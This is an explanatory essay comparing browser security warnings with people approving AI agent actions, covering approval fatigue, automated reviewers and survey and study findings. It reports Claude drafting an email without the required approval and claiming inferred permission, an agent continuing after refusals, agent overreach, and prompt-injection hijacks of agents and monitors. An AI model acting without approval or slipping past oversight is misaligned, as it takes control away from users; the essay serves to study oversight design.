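# Disanalogies between heeding security warnings and approving AI agent actions

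## What a security warning asks and what an approval request asks

A security warning is a message from a browser, operating system or other software that a type of hazard may be present, and it prompts the user to stop or continue. An approval request prompts a person to allow or deny one action proposed by an AI agent, a program in which a language model operates other software on someone's behalf. Research on security warnings goes back to the early 2000s, and much of it found that people pay less attention to messages they see often. Approval requests are newer, and researchers know far less about how people answer them, so writers on agents draw on the warning research. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite it when they predict that frequent prompts will lead users to grant too much. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human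 Interaction Problem*, compare approval prompts with browser warnings that people dismiss unread. Whether the findings on warnings apply to approval requests depends on how much the two kinds of message have in common.

### A certificate warning and an email

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a signed file that identifies the site, and the browser checks the signature against a list of authorities. If the check fails, the browser halts the connection and shows a full-page warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe the warning they designed for Google Chrome in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). (SSL is the old name of the encryption protocol now called TLS.) Under the heading "Your connection is not private", the warning states that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information from the site, for example passwords, messages or credit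 cards. A bright blue button takes her back to safety, and to continue to the site she has to use a dark grey text link.

Suppose a user has asked an agent to finish next year's budget and get it to her accountant. Partway through, a box appears with the text "Send email to Dana Ortiz with attachment budget-2027.xlsx?" and two buttons, Allow and Deny.

Chrome's designers wrote the warning in advance, with the same wording for everyone, and an attacker on the network can't influence the text. It is less clear who wrote the email request. Trusted software may have generated it from the exact action about to run, without using the agent's own account, which makes it a system-written request. Or the agent may have written the description, perhaps with a reason ("Dana needs the final figures today"), which makes it an agent-written request. Even a system-written request reflects the agent's choices,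 since the agent picked the file and the recipient and drafted the email.

A certificate warning concerns an attacker between the user's computer and the site's server. Felt and colleagues say an informed user would consider how much she trusts the local network, how sensitive her data on that site are, and whether a site with that reputation is likely to have a faulty certificate. When an AI agent asks for approval to email a file to Dana, the user has to decide whether it is the right file, whether Dana is the right person, and whether she wants it sent now.

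The software cannot settle either matter for her. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, point out that browsers usually cannot tell an attack from a harmless fault such as a badly configured server, which is why they leave the choice to the user instead of blocking the page. She may know something useful, such as that she is on hotel wifi that wants a login, or that the site is her employer's internal server and has always produced this error. But she cannot see whether somebody is intercepting the connection either. She is better placed to judge the email, because she knows what she meant by "my accountant" and that Dana left the firm in June. Wang and colleagues base much of their case for keeping people involved on this point. They argue that some context about the user is missing from her instructions and that no model, however capable, can supply it. That seems right about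 her intentions, but not about the state of the spreadsheet after an hour of the agent's editing, which she would have to open the file to find out. A request's verification cost is the time and effort a person needs to find out whether it is safe. Checking the email takes a minute or two, but most people could not check the certificate warning at all.

A user who heeds a security warning has to wait for whatever she wanted from the site, while one who denies an agent's email turns down a step in work she ordered herself, and the agent may then stop, propose something else or leave her to send the file by hand. If she clicks through a certificate warning, the page loads whether or not an attacker is intercepting the connection, and if she turns back, she never learns if there was one. If she approves an email that sends a budget to the wrong Dana, she may well find out when that Dana replies,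 but the file may also sit in a stranger's inbox for months without anyone telling her. Feedback on approvals is therefore better than feedback on warnings, but it is patchy and comes after the email has gone.

The contrast is less clear for some warnings. As DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026), Chrome began in October 2026 to ask every user's permission by default before making an unencrypted connection. That message concerns one particular site and requires the user's consent, much like an approval request, although the user, not an agent, chose the destination. Other warnings have little to do with any attack under way. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), from 15 March 2027 visitors will see a full-page warning at any site whose certificate traces back to an authority with a type of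 signing key that Chrome is retiring.

### How agents ask

An agent acts through tool calls, which are single operations it has software perform, such as running a command, sending an email or deleting a file. The user seldom orders these one by one. She gives the agent a delegated task, and approval requests arise as the agent carries it out. An overreach action is one that goes beyond what the task called for, such as emailing a budget to someone when the user asked only for the budget to be finished.

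Wang and colleagues catalogued 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, using public documentation. Fifteen used runtime approval, pausing the agent to ask a person. Most of these asked about single commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan at the start and the resulting code changes at the end. Users can also set standing rules that allow or deny a tool in advance, and many prompts include an "always allow" button that creates such a rule. Some systems let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and ask only when it needs access to something outside. Anthropic credits this arrangement with an 84 per cent cut in prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. Despite this use in industry, only five of the 59 academic papers in the survey proposed a mechanism for runtime approval.

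Approval requests also differ in how much they show, from a bare "Allow this action?" to a full display of every proposed change to a file. Wang and colleagues found that the fuller displays mostly accompany plans and file edits, while the ordinary request about a command shows a single line of raw text. Most people may therefore learn very little from an approval request, even when it specifies the action exactly.

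Another arrangement is automated review, in which a model or rule, rather than a person, allows, blocks or escalates an agent's actions. Michael and Roesner found it when they tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They connected the agents to a Gmail account created for the test, asked them to draft and send an email, and repeated the task under each permission setting.

Four of the five agents asked the user for permission at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and accessed Gmail without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked by default and had a single switch for automated review of all tools. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked for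 access to files but gave the user no way to revoke it later in the session. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Yet with "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed a call marked as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

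These products change quickly and outsiders cannot inspect how they work, so the details may already be out of date. Michael and Roesner's general complaint, that users had to choose between a great many prompts and an automated reviewer they had little control over, is more likely to remain true. Their Claude result is also hard to reconcile with the survey by Wang and colleagues, which reports that none of its 21 systems uses a model to check actions against the user's original instructions, and that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. In the draft-email case, a model apparently did just that. Users of such a system cannot tell from the approval requests they receive how many other actions went ahead without a request.

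### Three ways to a careless yes

Habituation is the decline in a person's response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), call it a major contributor to people's failure to heed warnings, and argue that it can spread to similar messages. Approval fatigue is a broader term for the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval requests, whether from habituation, tiredness or a learned expectation that requests are harmless. The broad term is convenient, but it obscures the differences between these causes of careless approval.

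People sometimes respond to a security warning they haven't read. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2006 experiment by Dhamija and colleagues in which 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it. Only one could say afterwards what the warning had been about.

People sometimes read a security warning and don't understand it. Felt and colleagues gathered 7,537 short survey responses on the certificate warnings of four browsers and on their own redesign, and comprehension was low for every text. Participants in earlier studies had thought such warnings were about viruses, cookies or software updates. Six people interviewed by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues thought they could ignore a certificate warning on a bank's website because banks have good security. In fact, a warning there is more likely to be real, because a bank is unlikely to misconfigure its certificate.

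Sometimes the user reads a request, understands it well enough, and expects it to be harmless because the earlier ones were. That expectation is often correct. Akhawe and Felt cite a finding that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false warnings, and they allow that clicking through those warnings may be safe and rational. Whether a quick approval is careless depends on the share of requests that are harmful or unauthorised (the prevalence) and on how much damage one wrong approval can do.

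An observer who sees only a fast click on Allow cannot tell whether the person did not look at the request, could not follow the text, or has learned that the answer is nearly always yes. These problems need different remedies. A more striking design may get someone to look, but it will not help a person who cannot follow the text, and clearer text will do little for a person who approves out of habit.

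### What the warning research found

Most of the early evidence came from laboratory studies and suggested that many people ignore security warnings. In 2009 Sunshine and colleagues found that between 55 and 100 per cent of participants clicked through certificate warnings, depending on the browser and the website. But when Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through.

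Akhawe and Felt used field data from the usage reports that some Chrome and Firefox users agree to send. They counted 25,405,944 warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013, and calculated how often people clicked through each type.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (site imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
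| SSL certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, but even its click-through rate was well below the one claimed by Wang and colleagues, who write that users click through more than 90 per cent of SSL warnings without reading them. They cite an interview study of professional security analysts for that number.

The data still contained signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 81.8 per cent of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common certificate error, against 57.4 per cent of those about an expired certificate. They were also faster, with about half clicking within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as warning fatigue, but they recognise that the two errors differ in more than frequency, because an expired certificate turns up on a site that used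 to work and may simply surprise people. Some of those who went ahead were evidently thinking, since in 21.3 per cent of cases where Firefox users opened the dialog for making an exception, they unticked the box that would have made it permanent.

A clickthrough rate depends partly on whether the browser remembers exceptions, as Firefox did and Chrome did not. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50 per cent. In Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90 per cent for the same behaviour. An "always allow" button would distort an agent's approval rate in the same way. Clickthrough rates also don't measure how often people accept real danger. For agents, that measure is the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals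 that people approve. Akhawe and Felt could not calculate a comparable rate for certificate warnings because they could not distinguish attacks from false alarms. Malware and phishing warnings were nearly all correct, so their clickthrough rates show that people accepted real danger roughly between a fourteenth and a quarter of the time.

All this describes the browsers of 2013. Chrome has since replaced the certificate warning that did so badly with a redesign by Felt and colleagues, which raised the share of warnings that users heeded from 37 to 62 per cent. People understood the new text hardly better than the old. Felt and colleagues credit the visual design, which steers even confused users towards the safe button. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they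 met real warnings. Their reasons for going on or turning back varied with the situation, and no single failure, including habituation, dominated.

Browser makers also worked to keep warnings rare. In a trial of Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, found that the median user saw fewer than one a week, partly because Chrome does not keep repeating the warning for sites a person visits regularly. Wang and colleagues say that one programming job, such as restructuring a login system, can set off dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code. They give this as an illustration, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, a developer may answer more prompts in an afternoon than the number of unencrypted-site warnings the median Chrome user sees in several months.

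On numbers alone, then, approval requests should fare worse than today's browser warnings. Whether they do depends on how people respond to the differences between the messages. An approval request describes a specific action. Details such as the name of a file and a recipient may keep the user reading even at the fortieth request, or she may skip them as more text. The request also arrives in the middle of a task she has delegated. She may judge better because she has the goal in mind, or worse because she wants the work finished. Finally, the agent that needs her approval may have written the request, and its explanation could help her see what she is allowing or mainly make her more likely to say yes.

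## The case that approval requests are warnings again

Many people who build coding agents think these differences matter little compared with one similarity. Approval requests keep coming, nearly all of them are harmless, and people learn to click Allow. On this view, someone supervising an agent will respond like a Chrome user in 2013 who kept seeing the same certificate error.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, asking before every command keeps users safe but means a lot of clicking, and in time people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic's developers gave this loss of attention as a reason for building auto mode, the automated review in Claude Code.

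Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares approving agents' actions to answering hospital alarms. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he describes a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day in an emergency room. After weeks of false alarms her discipline slips, and eventually she misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad follows, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working. He expects people who approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, warns that too many requests make approval "reflexive rather than deliberate", and that liability then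 falls on reviewers who never had a fair chance of doing the job well.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, agrees about the problem but has doubts about the proposed solution. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click OK every few steps will not make them behave safely.

Some users say the same of themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Still, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, considerably more than people's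 responses to dangerous requests would suggest.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. The figure had reached 97 per cent by August 2026, when the company made automated review the default on most subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic sees this high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

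That concession weakens the inference a good deal. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99.9 per cent of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that takes over from the user when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI reports that it approves around 99 per cent of those actions. Software does not get tired, so an approval rate in the high nineties cannot by itself be evidence of fatigue. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. This is stronger evidence against fatigue, although plans may simply need changing more often than commands do.

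The settings people choose are better evidence that they dislike being asked. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because it can run whatever program the agent writes. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some time bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

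People who write these rules may have stopped reading the prompts, or they may have read many and concluded that they weren't worth the interruption. Either way, they no longer see the commands that can do the most damage. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for its customers, advises against unrestricted grants of this kind because they remove human oversight from an entire class of operations.

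### The swapped command

Approval rates and settings don't show what people do when a request is dangerous. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code or real projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the command.

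The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, which makes their unsafe approval rate 86.4 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
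|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

There is little sign here that people and software make different mistakes and so could cover for each other. Testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5 per cent of those it missed. If they had reviewed everything that auto mode let through and caught the same 5 per cent, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

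But anyone who understood these commands could have seen that they were dangerous without knowing the project. People have an advantage over software mainly when an action is wrong only because the user didn't want it. In its earlier account, Anthropic says that when auto mode missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the history of the shared code. A tester in an artificial project has few wishes of her own that the agent could go against. The study is therefore good evidence about how well people spot dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about how well they spot actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

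The result is also worse than the research on warnings would suggest. Most browser users in Akhawe and Felt's data heeded malware and phishing warnings, but those warnings stated that something was wrong. The testers saw an ordinary prompt containing an unusual command and had to notice the danger themselves, so habituation may not be the main reason they did so much worse.

### Most of the failure came early

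Anthropic's strongest evidence for fatigue is that people did worse as sessions got longer. They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a relative fall of more than two-thirds. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Yet people approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who met the dangerous command early, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, preventing only 4 per cent of the 910 failures. Even among people who had answered 50 prompts or more, the early rate would account for 83 of every 95 failures. Most of the failure was therefore present before much fatigue could have built up within the session. The early figure may still include some fatigue, because Anthropic does not say how many prompts count as early, and attention could collapse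 within the first five.

Part of the explanation may be that the testers had nothing to lose. A tester who believes the environment is disposable can reasonably approve almost anything, from the first prompt to the last. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three of the interviewees said they paid less attention there. The same doubt applied to the early laboratory studies of browser warnings. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual, so the artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction.

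Others may have read the command and failed to see what it would do. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous, but it does not report whether the testers understood them. A system administrator can easily understand a line of shell code that means little to someone who mostly designs web pages. AWS treats this as a separate problem from the volume of requests, and warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, the data it used or the likely consequences.

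Many developers may also not regard these prompts as something to check. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference well within chance. So the developers who approve actions without close review are not simply careless, and they may have decided to check the code instead.

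Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The answers are self-reports and cannot establish a cause, but they are more consistent with a settled practice of approving requests than with attention that runs out during the day.

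Fatigue could still be responsible for such a practice if it builds up over months. Professional testers may have answered thousands of prompts before the study and arrived with the habit of clicking Allow. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar slow change in a related task, the review of pull requests written by agents. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 reviewers over seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

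Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than trust alone, because people who approved more also commented less. That is suggestive, but a reviewer whose trust was justified would also find less to comment on. They did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates during the period. Judging a pull request also takes far longer than answering a prompt. Their design does have the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

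Anthropic compared early and late prompts across different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. With one trial per person, we also can't tell whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads about one prompt in seven.

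The study cannot separate these causes because it reports only whether each person approved the command. Measuring reading times, or asking afterwards what the command would have done, would help distinguish people who did not look from people who did not understand. Making the first prompt dangerous would show what habits and expectations testers already had, especially if some had never used an agent. Adding a group who worked on their own code would show how much it matters that testers had nothing at stake.

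### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison comes from real work, where users did have something to lose. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, including only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

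These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. If it flags auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the harmful ones will make up a smaller share even if auto mode prevents nothing. Users also chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or habits. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run under the broad standing rules that many users have, without anyone approving them individually. The comparison supports the claim that auto mode is safer than manual mode as people use it, but it cannot show that tired people approved the harmful actions.

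The company published all this to justify auto mode, which it also wanted because it lets Claude work for longer without interruption. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, preferably making the commands and the position of each swap public. But the choice of analysis alone probably didn't produce a gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent.

### Fewer prompts and automated review

Anthropic and OpenAI conclude that people should see far fewer approval requests and that a model should review most of the rest. Anthropic's auto mode allows file reads and searches without review, as well as edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. A fast filter, tuned to be suspicious, checks each action, and the model reasons at more length about any that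 the filter flags. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI says that under its own version Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often.

Anthropic's experiment supports automated review much more strongly than it supports asking people less often. Testers who had seen few prompts still caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, so cutting prompts would not make people good reviewers of the rest. Fewer prompts might have that effect if people give more attention to a request that appears once a week than to the first few in a busy session, but the study did not test that.

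AWS recommends letting agents carry out read-only operations without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It recommends using fixed rules to identify risky actions, with a language model's opinion as an option. Brandwine also wants a named person to be responsible for whatever an agent does, even when nobody approved the individual step.

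Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent unless people take more care when the stakes are visible. Of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent reported checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

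Willison responded to the August study by noting that auto mode still failed to stop 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He thinks it is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of its safety and would rather limit what an agent can reach. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) had already called for such limits in March, proposing a default sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections. One of its examples is a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The fetching tool then sends the user's data to an attacker. Willison cannot see how auto mode would prevent this, and a person reading the request would probably do no better, because the command looks ordinary.

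The 11 per cent may also understate the miss rate for overreach actions. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, an earlier version of auto mode missed about nine, or 17 per cent. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. But on synthetic attacks built by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, partly by using attacks that Apollo had shared.

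How much the remaining misses matter depends on how many dangerous actions agents propose. At the rates in the August study, a person lets through nearly eight times as large a share of them as auto mode does, so auto mode would allow more harm in total only if agents running under it proposed about eight times as many. Longer unattended runs will increase the number, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much. A sandbox limits the damage from each miss. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent that sends email or deploys code needs an opening in the sandbox for those actions, and a person or an automated reviewer still has to decide which of them to allow.

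## The case that people can judge a specific proposal

There is a good case that approving an agent's action is closer to checking an assistant's work than to heeding a security warning. Someone who reads a letter before her assistant posts it needs only a clear idea of what she wanted the letter to do, not training in fraud. Likewise, a person who answers an approval request set the task herself, so she has the information the decision depends on. If people answer badly, the cause may be that the requests show too little and arrive too often, and better requests might fix this.

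### What the user knows

*Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings*, by Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack of Microsoft's Usable Security team, gave the company's engineers an early version of this argument. It advises them to interrupt a user only when the software cannot take a safe course by itself. The user should also have a realistic way to reach the right answer, whether or not there is an attack. And the warning should draw on her "unique knowledge", something she knows and the software does not, such as whether she is on a network at home, at work or in an airport. By this standard the request to email a budget does much better than a certificate warning, because the user knows what she intends and the software does not.

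Wang and colleagues also base their case for human approval on the user's intentions, and they give examples of written instructions that don't fully express them. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may touch. An instruction to read a file and follow the directions in it may authorise whatever an attacker has put there. An automated reviewer that checks each action against such an instruction is limited by the same gaps.

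A general rule from the agent's developer will not fill those gaps either. In an example from Michael and Roesner, the developer lets agents send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share her passport details.

Wang and colleagues add that a reviewing model is open to the same attacks as the agent it guards, so planted text could hijack both. This part of the argument is weaker because it depends on how well models resist such attacks, whereas the gaps in the user's instructions would remain even if no attack succeeded. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newer models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running under Codex's automated review,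 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded.

None of this shows that people use what they know. Someone may know what they want the agent to do and still not check each of forty proposals against it in an afternoon.

### Rejected plans

Users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 per cent of single permission prompts, which is the best field evidence that people do compare a proposal with what they wanted. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that people look harder at plans. This is plausible because a plan describes what the agent would do to the user's project, so she can check it against what she had in mind, while a prompt for a shell command shows her one step, often in code.

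But users can reject a plan without having caught a danger. In plan mode, Claude reads files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user approves. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes two ordinary ways to approve, which differ in how much the agent will ask about afterwards, and one way to reject, "No, keep planning", which means telling Claude what to change. So a user who likes the plan but wants the tests written first picks the same option as a user who has noticed that it would wipe her database. A third user may see her idea written out and decide she no longer wants it. The plan has helped her decide, but she has not caught the agent doing anything wrong. A user can also correct the plan herself in a text editor and then approve it, in which case her objection would presumably count as an acceptance.

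Many of users' objections to agents' work are of this ordinary kind. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions from 707 software repositories, sorts users' pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach. One session went badly because the agent kept adjusting the wrong animation parameter despite the user's repeated corrections. A count of objections in that session would be high, but it would not measure safety.

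The two rejection rates also measure different things. If every task ends with an approved plan, a 39 per cent rate means that users reject about two drafts for every three they approve, and a minority who revise repeatedly could account for most of the rejections. But a task involves many prompts. At a 3 per cent rate, 13 prompts produce as many refusals on average as one plan does, so a developer who answers dozens of prompts for each plan may refuse more commands than plans.

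Still, the 39 per cent is evidence that people who use agents have opinions about proposals and act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they stop reading whatever the agent shows them. But Anthropic reports no test of whether they would notice a dangerous step inside a plan.

### What practitioners say they check

Software practitioners describe judging single requests in much the same way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners between June and August 2026 and found that they ask whether a request fits the task. One interviewee would probably allow an action "if it makes sense for the task" and decline one that seemed unrelated. In a follow-up survey, 67.3 per cent of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that did not match the task.

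Similarly, 63.6 per cent said they check unexpected requests more carefully. People also pay closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69.2 per cent were less likely to let an agent delete files. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the C drive, wants to know why a deletion is necessary and then prefers to do it by hand. Many respondents also set absolute limits, though they may not hold to this in practice: 61.7 per cent said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent said they would never grant administrator rights.

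However, people review requests less carefully when the requests are familiar and numerous. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all alike, and said there was no way to go through them all. Another approves without much thought when a deadline is near. Many who do look at a request look at only part of it. A third of respondents skim, 31.8 per cent check which file the request names, and a quarter focus on the command or title.

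These answers fit the argument from intent, since people who check for task fit and surprise are using what they know about their own work. But the answers probably also overstate how careful and well informed the respondents are. In the survey, 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, yet under half said they read the requests carefully. Seventy-three per cent claimed a full understanding of what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to describe their understanding in conversation, called it partial or said they had none. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples directly, but one would expect this difference if ticking a box is easier than giving an explanation. Their respondents were also volunteers, some recruited from online forums about AI agents, and may care about permissions more than most people do. Even with a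 better sample, people could not report requests they had approved without noticing.

The interviews also raise doubts about what a refusal achieves. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and carried on. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password, as well as a single action, such as reading one password file. A user who rejects a plan can already do this by explaining what is wrong with it.

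### Data the task does not need

Knowing what one wants is not always enough to judge a proposal. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people in the United States train an imaginary personal assistant. (This is not the Wu who led the survey of 203 developers.) Participants picked the tools and data the assistant would need for various errands, and decided whether it could share particular data always, just this once, not this time or never. In a quarter of the 20 permission questions, the researchers slipped in data that the errand did not require.

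Participants' choices depended heavily on the kind of task and the tool involved. They chose "always share" in 55.6 per cent of cases about entertainment but in 22.2 per cent of those about finance. For travel, they let the assistant always share data with a calendar in 43.9 per cent of cases but with a cloud drive in 17.8 per cent, because the drive held passport scans and visa records. A single rule for travel would have suited few of them, which supports the view that people have specific preferences about specific requests.

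When participants correctly believed that the assistant did not need an item, they withheld it 62.5 per cent of the time, but when they wrongly believed that it did, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. Someone who wants a flight booked knows her goal, but she may not know whether the booking tool needs her passport number, and she may simply believe the agent about that. The argument from intent conflates knowing the goal with knowing what the task requires, which depends on tools and procedures.

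Participants seem to have filled the gap by judging how sensitive the data were. They withheld social security numbers in 46.3 per cent of cases where the task needed them, and shared a workspace name in 88.9 per cent of cases where the task did not need it. They shared too much far more often than too little, and only 18.7 per cent of them made the right choice for at least nine items in ten. They made these mistakes even though the researchers had first asked them about privacy and had warned them on every permission question that the assistant might collect data it did not need, which is more help than people get outside a study.

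Wu and colleagues also used a model to predict users' answers. Their best model got 85.1 per cent of the "always" and "never" decisions right. About 69 per cent of those decisions were to share, so always predicting "share" would have scored about 69 per cent. Without any record of a user's earlier decisions, the model scored 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than that baseline. With the user's decisions on one to four errands, it scored 77.7 per cent. The useful information did come from the user, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but a few past answers supplied a good part of it, and the user did not have to be present for each new decision.

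### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people judge actions rather than data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day in August 2026. The assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the travel plans in the evening.

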